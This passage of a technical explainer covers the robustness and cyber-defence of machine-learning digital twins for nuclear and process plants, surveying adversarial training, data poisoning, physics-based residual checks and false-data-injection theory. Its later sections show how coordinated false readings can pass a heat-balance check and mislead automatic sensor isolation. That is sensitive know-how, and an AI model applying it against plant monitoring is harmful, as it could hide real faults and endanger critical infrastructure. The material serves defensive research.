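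Physics-corrected labels need a simulator that can compute the answer for any altered input, and most twins built on surrogates already have one. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) also uses the simulator's gradients, which show how the true answer changes with each input. The search can then target inputs where the model's output differs from the simulator's, rather than inputs that only cause a large change in the model's output. On standard equation benchmarks, this improved both robustness and ordinary accuracy, and deeper use of the simulator also made training more efficient.

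### A test on Burgers' equation

The test closest to nuclear twins comes from members of the group that attacked the heat-exchanger models. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, trained neural operators on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a wave that steepens as it travels and spreads out through friction:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the speed of the fluid and ν is its viscosity. The model takes the initial speed at 64 points and predicts the speed along the whole line one time unit later. It is a DeepONet, the basic design from which two of the heat-exchanger models derive.

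The perturbations are smooth bumps. Each covers about 20 of the 64 points and can be up to 0.3 high, which is 30% to 60% of a typical starting peak. The group compared five ways of training, each limited to 600 simulations. In two, the program repeatedly attacked the partly trained model, ran new simulations with bumps where the attacks had worked best, and retrained. It began with 50 simulations and added 20 per round. At least 30% of each new batch consisted of smooth profiles, and that minimum rose if accuracy on clean data fell.

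Two of the five also used an input filter, a small network that compresses the 64 values to 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original. Compression tends to remove sharp local features and keep the broad shape.

| Training | Clean error | Attacked error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth profiles only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% of profiles with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
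| Smooth profiles only, with input filter | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Bumps where attacks succeeded | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Bumps where attacks succeeded, with input filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The error under attack is measured by comparing the model's output with the true solution for the altered input. Unlike the measure in the heat-exchanger study, it therefore includes only the model's own error.

Training on random bumps with correct answers, which needs no adversarial search, accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement in attacked error. Targeting the weak points then cut the remaining attacked error by more than half. It also nearly halved the clean error, so the trade-off seen in the linear example did not appear here. This is probably because the labels were physics-corrected, so every extra simulation gave the model correct information about the equation.

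In the best result, the error under attack (0.83%) is lower than the error on clean inputs (1.21%). The worst-case error can't be lower than the clean error on the same inputs, because an attacker can always choose a bump of height zero, which changes nothing. Either the two figures come from different test inputs or the search did not find the worst bumps. In both cases, 0.83% is better read as the error on difficult bumps than as an upper limit on the error.

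It is also a poor measure of how far a false reading would mislead an operator. These bumps are too large for the group's argument that small changes to the input barely alter the true solution. Diffusion alone would lower a bump from 0.3 to about 0.22 by the end of the run. By a rough estimate that ignores the equation's nonlinear term, the bump changes the solution by between a quarter and a half of the solution's overall size. A nearly perfect model reproduces that change, so if the bump were false data, the operator would see a profile that is wrong by that much, and the model's own error would add little.

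The paper calls its results preliminary and acknowledges their limits. Training and testing used the same family of bumps and the same kind of search, and each figure comes from a single run. The group did not compare its method with classical adversarial training on the same budget, nor did it test a reactor model or even the heat exchanger from its earlier work.

Doing the same for the heat exchanger would take far more computing time. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, 600 simulations would take 450 to 900 hours, and a plant model with many more inputs would probably need more than 600. Engineers might also have to repeat the work for each model design, because simulations aimed at one model's weak points may do little for another's. In the heat-exchanger study, Roy and colleagues found that single-reading attacks developed against S-DeepONet succeeded against the other designs only 2%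 to 6% of the time.

### Tests on industrial fault diagnosis

Classical adversarial training, in which altered inputs keep their original labels, has a longer record in the process industries. Researchers usually test it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used since 1993 to compare control and fault-diagnosis methods.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, trained three neural networks to identify the plant's condition from 52 signals over 32 time steps. There were 28 kinds of fault, and the networks were right 89% to 91% of the time. The researchers then tried six attacks, which could shift every value by up to 0.3 standard deviations. It is reasonable to keep the original labels for the altered data, because a shift that small should rarely turn one fault into another.

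The unprotected networks failed under small shifts. Under PGD, shifts of at most 0.015 standard deviations cut the accuracy of one, a temporal convolutional network, from 90% to 55%. The next table gives that network's accuracy against three of the attacks at the largest shift, 0.3 standard deviations. PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks with different search methods. In the black-box attack, the attacker trains a copy of the network on the original's inputs and outputs, then attacks the copy.

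| Defence | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Attack through a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 19% | 33% |
| Adversarial training | 73% | 72% | 74% |
| Autoencoder (rebuilds the input before use) | 66% | 64% | 53% |
| Quantisation (rounds the input to fixed steps) | 30% | 71% | 37% |
| Gradient regularisation (penalises sensitivity) | 19% | 5% | 35% |
| Distillation (retrains on softened answers) | 81% | 23% | 26% |

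Adversarial training is the only defence that kept accuracy above 70% in all three columns. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 90% to 77%, which means the network made 23 wrong diagnoses in every 100 instead of 10.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much one wrong diagnosis matters. Against full-strength PGD, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of cases are under attack, which no plant expects. But an attacker chooses when to strike, and one wrong diagnosis during a real emergency could matter more than many harmless ones, so average accuracy may be the wrong measure. A network that is wrong in nearly a quarter of cases when there is no attack is also dangerous, because operators may stop trusting it.

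Pozdnyakov and colleagues kept the original accuracy of 90% on clean data by training on one-step attacks of a single size, 0.1. However, the resulting network was vulnerable to attacks of sizes 0.05 and 0.2. Protection against large changes does not automatically cover smaller ones when training skips the search for the worst change in the whole set. The group later combined one-step training with fine rounding of the inputs and kept 89% accuracy on clean data, but strong PGD attacks still succeeded.

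An earlier study, *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022), tested a black-box attack that could change only one process variable. On Tennessee Eastman data, the one-variable attack succeeded nearly as often as the strongest gradient-based attack of the time, which changed every variable. On a second data set, about faults in steel plates, it succeeded more often. Adversarial training against one-variable changes defended the classifiers and, according to Zhuo and colleagues, made their predictions more accurate, whereas the later study found a 13-point loss. A possible reason for the difference is that changing one variable leaves all the others intact, so the classifier can still work out the right answer from them.

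Chae and colleagues plan to train their nuclear diagnosis module adversarially and compare this with two milder methods, which blend training records or soften their labels, but they report no robustness figures. No later test on a reactor twin or a nuclear diagnosis system seems to have been published.

### Why it became the standard baseline

Distillation has the highest score in the table against PGD, at 81%, but drops to 23% against Carlini-Wagner, barely better than no defence. It flattens the gradients that PGD follows, so PGD misses harmful inputs that a different search can still find. Researchers call this gradient masking. It may not hinder a black-box attacker at all, as the last column shows.

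*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defences that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks tailored to each broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Since then, researchers proposing a new defence have been expected to compare it with adversarial training and to test it against attacks that take the defence into account.

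Croce and Hein later automated much of the testing with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. According to *Auto-ART*, they applied it to more than 50 defended models and found that most were over 10 percentage points less accurate under attack than reported. Tests of digital twins call for the same caution, because a PGD test alone would have made two of the heat-exchanger models look safer than they were.

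Even the defence that survived these tests leaves many errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the usual test lets an attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network adversarially trained with PGD correctly classified 47% of images attacked with AutoAttack at the smallest of four attack sizes and 11% at the largest, where guessing would score 10%. Large networks with far more training data do much better, and by 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% on the usual test. About a quarter of the images were still misclassified after a change that most people would hardly see, even though this problem has received far more research than nuclear twins have.

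These percentages show that adversarial training reduces an attacker's success without eliminating it, even under the conditions it was designed for. They can't be converted into errors in temperature or pressure, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while a twin's estimate can be slightly off without harm.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Outside those conditions, the protection can disappear. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

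For a plant, the perturbation set has to reflect which sensors an attacker can reach and how far the attacker can shift their readings. The Tennessee Eastman tests allowed tiny changes to every reading, while the heat-exchanger attacks made large changes to a few. Some heat values in the heat-exchanger attacks could move by about three standard deviations, ten times the largest shift in the Tennessee Eastman tests. Training a twin against small changes to every reading gives no assurance that it will withstand an attacker who controls a single transmitter and can report any value within its range.

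The choice of perturbation set also affects the model that training produces. In the example of the two sensors that measure the same temperature, if the attacker can move both by ε, weights of 2 and 0 are as good as 1 and 1, because the absolute weights add up to 2 either way. If the attacker controls only one sensor, weights of 1 and 1 are better because they halve the largest possible shift, so only this second perturbation set leads training to use the spare sensor.

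Defending against every kind of change at once tends to reduce accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes two CIFAR-10 models with the same network design. The one trained against a single type of change correctly classified 8,706 of 10,000 unaltered images, compared with 8,174 for the one trained against that type and two others. Their training methods also differed in other ways, so the two additional types may not explain the whole gap, but its direction agrees with the linear example.

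### Poisoned training records

Adversarial training varies the inputs x but assumes that the recorded answers y are right, so it cannot correct a poisoned record and may amplify the damage. Suppose an attacker has altered the power and temperature records so that 1% of extra power appears to add only 1 °C instead of 2 °C. Ordinary training would then learn a weight of 1. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5% would learn 0.4, because it shrinks a weight that is already too small.

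Physics-corrected labels offer some protection against corrupted plant records because they come from a simulator instead. This works only if the simulator is sound. Engineers often calibrate simulators against plant records, so corrupted records could still affect the labels.

Chae and colleagues describe a subtler form, the hidden-trigger backdoor. The attacker plants a pattern in part of the training data, and the finished model behaves normally until that pattern appears in its input, when it gives the diagnosis the attacker wants. The model can therefore pass acceptance tests on clean data. Adversarial training would expose the trigger only if the pattern lay inside the perturbation set and the search found it. Neither is likely, because the attacker designed the pattern to stay hidden.

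### What an accurate model cannot avoid

A false reading that describes a possible plant state is beyond the reach of any training, however good the labels and however wide the perturbation set. Roy and colleagues give a mathematical version of this point in their heat-exchanger paper. Let s be the sensitivity of the true system to its most influential input. Suppose the model's outputs are within η of the truth and its sensitivities within Lη, where L is a constant. Then an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can always find a change δ for which

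‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≥ εs − εLη − (a term of order ε²)

As the model improves, η approaches zero and the right-hand side approaches εs, the response of the real system. In the coolant example, s is 2 °C per 1% of power. If the model's sensitivity is correct to within 0.1, an attacker who can add 0.5% to the power reading can move the estimate by at least 0.5 × (2 − 0.1) = 0.95 °C. A model whose estimate moved less would underestimate the effect of real changes in power.

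The theorem sets a minimum for the attacker's effect but no maximum. It requires the model's sensitivities to be accurate as well as its outputs, and ordinary testing checks only the outputs. For example, the function 2x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 away from 2x, but its slope varies between −8 and 12. A twin with this kind of error would pass every accuracy test and still overreact to small changes in its inputs. Adversarial training can remove this excess sensitivity, and the theorem does not rule that out.

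Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses they observed follow from faithful approximation and are "not engineering failures". Their measurements count against this. If all four models had accurate sensitivities, those sensitivities would be nearly the same, but the models differed widely in how many inputs mattered and how often attacks succeeded. Most of that difference must come from the models, so better design and training could reduce it.

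They also say there are only four defences against the trade-off: tighter limits on inputs, outputs confined to a few fixed patterns, sensitivity spread over more inputs, and lower accuracy. For a model that already meets the theorem's conditions, the second and third work only by reducing accuracy, because they would remove sensitivity that the plant itself has. They also take the model's inputs as given, so they leave out a second, independent instrument, which could expose the false reading without making the twin less accurate.

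## How are a twin's outputs checked against physics?

Redundancy means having a second source for the same quantity. In direct redundancy, several sensors, such as three thermometers in the same pipe, measure the quantity. In analytical redundancy, engineers use a physical law to calculate it from other measurements. For example, they can calculate a reactor's heat output from coolant flow and temperature rise, without a power detector.

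When two sources for the same quantity disagree, it usually takes a third to show which one to reject. Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, note that commercial plants often have fewer than three sensors for quantities outside the safety systems, such as feedwater flow. Extra sensors cost money and may have to go into cramped or radioactive spaces. An equation can supply a missing value by calculating it from the readings of instruments the plant already has.

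### From a conservation law to an alarm

For coolant passing through a reactor core, conservation of energy gives

dH/dt = Q − w(h_out − h_in)

H is the heat stored in the coolant, Q the heat the core adds each second, w the mass flow, and h_in and h_out the heat each kilogram carries on its way in and out. In steady operation H stays constant, so the left side is zero. For a liquid that doesn't boil, h_out − h_in equals the heat capacity c times the temperature rise ΔT, which leaves

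Q = w · c · ΔT

If the flow is 100 kg/s, the heat capacity 5 kJ/(kg K) and the temperature rise 30 K, the core must be producing 100 × 5 × 30 = 15,000 kW, or 15 MW. A separate power detector should give the same figure, and the residual is the difference between the two figures.

If flow, temperature rise and power each have a standard error of 1%, and the errors are independent, the residual has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.7%. A threshold at three standard deviations is about 5.2%, or 0.78 MW, and corresponds to g = 9 in PUR-1's test. If the noise is normally distributed, genuine readings cross the threshold 0.27% of the time, or about ten times an hour at one reading a second.

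If someone raises the flow reading by 10%, to 110 kg/s, the computed heat becomes 16.5 MW and the residual exceeds the threshold on more than 99% of readings. A 4% increase gives 15.6 MW and triggers an alarm on only about a quarter of readings, so a single check usually misses it.

A monitor that counts alarms over a minute would still detect the rise in the alarm rate from 0.27% to 25% if the errors were independent from one reading to the next. Often they aren't. For example, a flow meter with a 1% calibration error is wrong by the same amount all day, which averaging can't remove. Engineers can instead record the residual during a period they trust and subtract it from later readings of the residual. In *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues did this with data from a pressurised-water reactor. The correction makes the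 check more sensitive, but it also makes any falsification already present during the trusted period part of the baseline.

Engineers check a twin's output by putting the predicted value into the equation in place of a measured one. If the twin predicts a temperature rise of 33 K while the flow is 100 kg/s, the equation gives 16.5 MW, which does not match a power reading of 15 MW.

### Finding the false channel

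The heat balance alone cannot show which reading is wrong. A flow reading that is 10% high, a temperature rise that is 10% high and a power reading that is 10% low all leave the same gap. Adding a second flow meter to the example gives three residuals, and each false reading affects only some of them.

| False reading | Flow A vs flow B | Heat from flow A vs power | Heat from flow B vs power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
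| Flow A | alarm | alarm | quiet |
| Flow B | alarm | quiet | alarm |
| Temperature rise | quiet | alarm | alarm |
| Power | quiet | alarm | alarm |

Each flow meter has its own pattern, called a fault signature. Temperature rise and power share a signature, so telling their faults apart would take another thermometer pair or power detector. The table also assumes that only one reading is false. If both flow meters read 10% high, they agree, and the pattern wrongly points to temperature or power.

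Ray and colleagues ran such a system on a working reactor, the 5-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reactor had four power sensors and four flow sensors but only two sources for the coolant's temperature rise, so the group calculated a third value from power and flow readings that had already passed their own checks.

The simple heat balance would have been too crude for this. At full power, the reactor's flow of 143 kg/s and temperature rise of about 7.75 °C imply 4.6 MW, about 4% below the power sensors' reading of 4.8 MW. The group's model, which includes heat that escapes into the reflector and shield around the core, gave a temperature rise of 7.74 °C, against 7.73 and 7.81 °C from the two sensors. They agree partly because the model was fitted to the reactor's own data.

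Instead of assuming normally distributed noise, the group gave each measurement an error bound b and accepted two measurements as consistent if

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ b₁ + b₂

For temperature rise, the bounds were 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so two values could differ by 0.6 to 1.0 °C, or 8% to 13% of the whole rise, before triggering an alarm. With bounds this wide, several months of testing produced practically no false alarms. When a flow sensor actually failed, the program isolated it at once and continued with the other three. It also caught most of the simulated faults, including miscalibrations, slow drifts and disconnected sensors, once the error exceeded the bounds.

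One of those tests is directly relevant to deliberate falsification. The group added an identical drift to both temperature sensors. Because the sensors still agreed with each other, the program rejected the calculated value, which was the only correct one. The disagreement between that value and the sensors nevertheless prompted an inspection, which revealed the real cause. An alarm that the readings no longer satisfy a physical law is therefore more useful than the program's identification of the faulty reading, at least where an attacker may control several sensors.

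### How PRO-AID works

Argonne National Laboratory has automated this reasoning for whole plant systems in software called PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis). According to Argonne, the user supplies a piping and instrumentation diagram, and the software builds a model from a library of components such as pumps, valves and heat exchangers. It then fits the model to plant data.

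Few plants measure everything such a model needs. PRO-AID fills some of the gaps with virtual sensors, which are quantities it calculates from conservation laws. If meters show 100 kg/s entering a junction and 60 kg/s leaving through one of its two branches, the calculated flow in the other branch is 40 kg/s. This value is less certain than a measured one. With 1% errors on both meters, its error is √(1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.2 kg/s, or 2.9%. Nguyen and colleagues note that residuals built on virtual sensors therefore take longer to reveal a fault.

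Their feedwater study shows how much of a commercial plant the method can cover. Modelling one feedwater heater requires at least six measurements. The two heaters nearest the steam generators lacked a flow meter, so the group used virtual sensors instead. The two heaters before them lacked two flow measurements, and neither flow could be calculated from the balances, so the group could not model those heaters. It also could not model the three main feed pumps. False readings from the unmodelled heaters and pumps would go unchecked unless they were used in equations for other equipment.

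Analytical redundancy relations are equations that should hold in a healthy plant. PRO-AID calculates a residual for each and applies a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the recent residuals fit "no change" and "the average has shifted". It then checks which residuals have shifted, much as in the table of flow meters above.

Nguyen and colleagues list 19 possible faults and six residuals for the two heaters and their sensors. Their table shows that only seven of the faults have a unique signature. When they added 3 °C to the recorded inlet temperature of one heater, five residuals responded and identified the sensor. Adding 3 °C to the outlet temperature left three candidates, because that sensor has no counterpart to compare it with.

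PRO-AID ranks the remaining candidates by Bayesian reasoning:

P(cause | pattern) ∝ P(pattern | cause) × P(cause)

When two causes produce the same pattern of readings, the readings cannot distinguish them, so the ranking depends entirely on how common each cause was assumed to be. If the software starts by treating fouling as 50 times as likely as falsification, those readings will leave that ratio unchanged.

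In a real event in the feedwater data, heat transfer appeared to fall in both heaters after a startup, and the plant operator later confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally. The residuals were consistent with either fouling in both heaters or a false reading of total feedwater flow. Nguyen and colleagues thought fouling was more likely, because a flow sensor was unlikely to drift that far in 17 days and then settle. That reasoning is sound for instrument failures, but it doesn't rule out an attacker, who could choose how the reading drifts.

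Two other PRO-AID features help with ordinary faults but need care for the same reason. PRO-AID automatically drops a sensor it judges to have failed, so in a case like the test with two drifting sensors, it might drop a genuine one. It also recalibrates itself during operation, so it could gradually accept false readings that change slowly enough.

### The sodium test loop

Argonne has tried PRO-AID on its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which has no nuclear core and circulates molten sodium to test components for sodium-cooled reactors. The tests concern a side circuit that cools some of the sodium until impurities settle out in a cold trap. A heat exchanger called an economizer transfers heat from the sodium flowing to the trap to the purified sodium flowing back.

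*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes an experiment in which the loop's operators added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple at the economizer. About a minute later, five residuals had responded, and together they pointed to that thermocouple. Most of the residuals are versions of one heat-transfer equation, each with a virtual value in place of a different thermometer's reading. The version that did not respond is probably the one that leaves out the falsified thermocouple. GPT-4, a language model, then explained the diagnosis to the operator.

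Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, turned the method to attacks. They added a constant 5 °C and some noise to readings from the same thermocouple. Their main check used the log mean temperature difference, which is the average temperature gap that drives heat across an exchanger:

ΔT_lm = (ΔT₁ − ΔT₂) / ln(ΔT₁/ΔT₂)

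Here ΔT₁ and ΔT₂ are the gaps between the hot and cold streams at the two ends. Some invented temperatures show why the check is sensitive. If the hot stream cools from 300 to 250 °C while the cold stream warms from 235 to 285 °C, the gap is 15 °C at both ends and on average. If the hot outlet falsely reads 255 °C, the gap at that end becomes 20 °C and the average 17.4 °C. The exchanger then appears to transfer 10% less heat across an average gap 16% wider, so its heat transfer per degree appears to drop suddenly by 22%.

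Blakely and colleagues also found that the heater on that pipe stayed on even though the falsified temperature was above 250 °C, the set point at which the heater should switch off.

In a harder case, the researchers gave two thermocouples a coordinated drift. The log mean temperature difference barely changed because it depends on the gaps between temperatures, not the temperatures themselves. The heater again contradicted its reading. According to the report, other relations should fail as well, but it shows no residuals for them. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for PRO-AID, and its glossary describes the evaluation as covering one scenario at one severity. The case shows that physics checks can expose a false reading, but it doesn't measure how reliably they do so.

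### Can physics separate a fault from an attack?

Blakely and colleagues propose sorting plant behaviour into three regimes. In the physical regime, readings satisfy physical laws, change smoothly and match what the controllers are doing, so the plant is healthy. In the mixed regime, the laws still hold but a component is failing, suddenly or gradually, and related sensors change together. In the unphysical regime, readings break a physical law or the control logic, which the researchers interpret as an attack on sensors, controls or both. They suggest responding by isolating the suspect sensor, verifying the controllers through another channel and switching to a backup where one exists.

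This scheme works badly for faulty sensors. A thermocouple that reads 10 °C too high breaks the heat balance whether it is worn out or someone has tampered with it. The bias that Dave and colleagues describe set off five residuals, so by the scheme's definition it should count as an attack. Blakely and colleagues nevertheless class a biased sensor as mixed, arguing that the controller acts on the faulty reading, whereas in an attack the controller's actions don't match the reading.

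That difference probably reflects how the group made the test. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, explains that they altered copies of recorded data rather than the live loop. The heater in the recording was responding to the true temperature, so it could not have reacted to a false value inserted later. Had the false value reached the controller, the heater would have switched off, just as with a faulty sensor. The heater check therefore shows where a false value entered, but not whether it was deliberate. It is still valuable for a twin because it can catch false data that reaches the twin but not the controls.

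*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested how well a twin can distinguish these three causes, though only in a simulation of four oil wells. The twin checks 15 instruments against twelve redundancy relations, and a trained classifier uses the residuals to identify the cause. In the main tests, the twin detected every attack, after a median of 1.7 hours. It correctly identified the cause as an attack only 42% of the time when the alarm was raised, and 73% of the time six hours later.

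The simulation makes some faults and attacks statistically alike, so no method could have separated them all. A plant with a different mix would give different percentages. The physics still helped a great deal. The classifier scored 0.82 with the residuals and 0.58 with raw signals alone, on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the possible causes. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that operators should raise the alarm quickly but treat the first diagnosis as provisional, which seems right for nuclear plants too.

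The order of Argonne's proposed steps is also a weakness. A statistical screen runs first, and only streams that look abnormal go on to PRO-AID. A falsification that passes the screen is therefore never checked against physics, and Argonne's own machine-learning detectors missed many simulated attacks. Running the physics check on all readings would avoid this problem.

### BALLAST: a learned twin with a mass-balance monitor

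A physics check can also protect a twin from the effects of corrupted training. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes pairing such a check with a learned twin in a simulated version of SWaT, a non-nuclear water-treatment test bed. BALLAST regularly changes the network addresses of the plant's controllers so that an intruder cannot map them. A change at a bad moment could disturb the process, so the twin first predicts its effect and blocks it if a tank level or the water's acidity would leave the safe range.

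Someone who poisons the twin could make it approve harmful changes. BALLAST therefore includes a separate monitor that doesn't consult the twin. For each tank it calculates

r = |dV/dt − inflow + outflow|

where V is the volume of water. It takes inflow and outflow from the commands to the valve and pump, with a flow meter as a cross-check. If 2.5 m³/h flows in and 1.8 flows out, the volume should rise by 0.7 m³/h. The monitor treats a gap of more than 0.35 m³/h as a failure of the balance. A level sensor that implies a rise of 1.2 m³/h would exceed this limit, and one that implies 1.0 would not.

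BALLAST then combines the balance with a check that the twin's prediction and the sensor readings agree to within 5% of the safe range.

| | Mass balance holds | Mass balance fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin agrees with sensors | Normal | Alarm: false readings that the twin has absorbed |
| Twin disagrees with sensors | Alarm if the gap opened within an hour: the twin is wrong | Neither rule applies |

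A gap that opens over weeks counts as wear and goes to maintenance. When either rule raises an alarm, BALLAST keeps the current network addresses and alerts an operator. Surprisingly, the table has no entry for readings that contradict both the twin and the mass balance. A crude falsification could produce such readings, and the two rules as published would ignore it.

In the poisoning tests, an attacker corrupted 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved a change that took the plant outside its safe range. Over 100 trials, the success rate fell from 78.5% without the monitor to 12.1% with it. These figures must be averages of some kind, because simple counts out of 100 would be whole numbers. If about 12 trials in 100 succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%, and even 20% would be a large improvement.

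The result does not cover attackers who know the balance equation and alter readings and command records together so that the equation still holds. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues exclude this attack, which they consider beyond the ability of an intruder with only network access.

Cold water in a tank is also easy to check because its level gives its mass directly. In a steam generator, boiling changes the density, so the level can rise while the mass falls. A nuclear version of the monitor would need a more complex mass balance with wider margins.

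### Where the balance is weakest

The heat balance in the worked example assumes steady operation. If power is rising and the 4,000 kg of coolant in and around the core warms by 0.1 K per second, the coolant absorbs 4,000 × 5 × 0.1 = 2,000 kW, or 2 MW. A check that leaves out this stored heat would show a gap of 13%, more than twice its threshold, even though every reading is genuine.

Engineers can put the storage term back, but this term depends on how fast the temperature is changing, which is hard to measure through noise. With random errors of 0.1 K in each reading, the difference between two readings a second apart is uncertain by 0.14 K, which corresponds to 2.8 MW. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays the alarm.

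The alternative is to widen the check's tolerance while conditions are changing. Ray and colleagues did this for one of the reactor's power sensors, which responds late because it measures radioactivity in coolant that has already left the core. This makes the check least sensitive during a power change, when operators may depend on the twin most.

Low power causes a similar problem because the temperature rise is a small difference between two large readings. If each thermometer is accurate to 0.2 K, the difference is uncertain by 0.28 K. That is 0.9% of a 30 K rise but 9.4% of the 3 K rise at one tenth of the power and the same flow. The three-sigma threshold grows from about 5% to nearly 30%.

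Unmeasured flows can look like false data. If 5 of the 100 kg/s leaves through an unmetered drain before it reaches the core, the other 95 kg/s warms by 31.6 K. The balance then gives 15.8 MW instead of the true 15 MW, which is right at the alarm threshold.

A balance must also be fitted to the plant it monitors. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved their system unchanged to a second simulated oilfield, false alarms rose to about one every two days, against a target of one every 20 days, and the classifier labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the physics model fixed this but required 60 three-day records of normal operation, or 180 days of data. A new reactor would have no such records when it starts up.

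Physics checks are most seriously limited when they share sensors with the twin. If someone falsifies the flow reading as 110 kg/s and the twin combines it with the true power of 15 MW, it predicts a temperature rise of 15,000 / (110 × 5) = 27.3 K. A check that recalculates power from the same false flow and this prediction gets 15 MW and finds nothing wrong. Any other false flow would also pass, because the twin has already used the equation that the check applies.

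The measured temperature rise would expose the falsification because it is still 30 K, which implies 16.5 MW at a flow of 110 kg/s. A physics check on a twin's output therefore needs at least one measurement that the twin did not use and that reaches the check by a route the attacker doesn't control. Two separate sensors don't provide independent evidence if their readings pass through the same gateway or historian.

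Calibration can also remove the independence between measurements. Operators of power reactors routinely adjust their neutron detectors to match a heat balance. If the flow reading used in that balance is false during the adjustment, the detectors take on the error and then agree with the false reading.

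## Which false readings can pass a physics check?

A physics check tests whether readings agree with one another. It can't show that they are true, so false readings that agree will pass. The heat balance needs only two of them. Suppose a core produces 15 MW while 100 kg/s of coolant warms by 30 K, and an attacker multiplies the flow reading by 0.9 and the temperature rise by 1/0.9. The readings become 90 kg/s and 33.3 K, and the calculated heat is

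90 × 5 × 33.3 ≈ 15,000 kW

This still matches the power detector. The residual is the same as before, so a tighter threshold would not help. The twin now shows a flow 10% too low and a core hotter than it really is. The opposite change is more dangerous, because it could hide a real loss of flow.

### The general result

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general form of this result. Grid control centres estimate the condition of the whole network from meter readings, using the model

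z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the n quantities that describe the grid's state, and e the meter errors. The matrix H gives the effect of each state quantity on each reading. The control centre chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best by least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. An alarm sounds if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

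Now let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors. In the formula for x̂, the added term becomes (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is simply c. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residual hasn't changed, because the altered readings are exactly what the meters would show if the true state were x + c. A better analysis of the same readings can't tell the two cases apart unless it also uses knowledge of which states are likely.

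Taking logarithms puts the heat balance in this form by turning multiplication into addition. The state then consists of the logarithms of flow and temperature rise, and the logarithm of power is their sum plus a constant. The attack in the example adds −0.105 to the logarithm of flow and +0.105 to the logarithm of temperature rise. These changes cancel in the sum, so the attacker does not need to alter the power detector's reading.

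### What the attacker must know and control

In a power grid, the attacker has to know H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Liu and colleagues point out that H changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to alter meters or their data, and many meters are in guarded substations.

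An attacker needs to know much less to get past a check on a plant's heat balance. The law is in textbooks, and the layout of the main coolant pipes doesn't change. The attacker in the example doesn't even need to know the coolant's heat capacity, because the cancellation doesn't depend on it.

Control over readings is the harder requirement. Liu and colleagues prove that when m readings are used to estimate n unknowns, a hidden attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n readings. The heat balance has three readings and two unknowns, so any two readings are enough. In large systems, the attacker may need only a small fraction of the readings. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into the estimate of one unknown.

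A second flow meter that the attacker can't reach would expose the false flow, because it would still read 100 kg/s while the altered one reads 90. If each meter has a standard error of 1%, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4%, so the gap is about seven standard deviations. A second pair of thermometers would also expose the attack by showing a temperature difference of 30 K instead of 33.3 K.

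The alarm would, however, identify the wrong instrument as faulty. The two flow meters disagree. The heat calculated from the false flow reading matches the power detector, but the heat calculated from the true reading is 16.7 MW. In the table of fault signatures for two flow meters, this pattern indicates a fault in the meter that is reading correctly. Software like PRO-AID would drop that meter, leaving three readings that agree perfectly. Engineers should exempt protected sensors from automatic removal.

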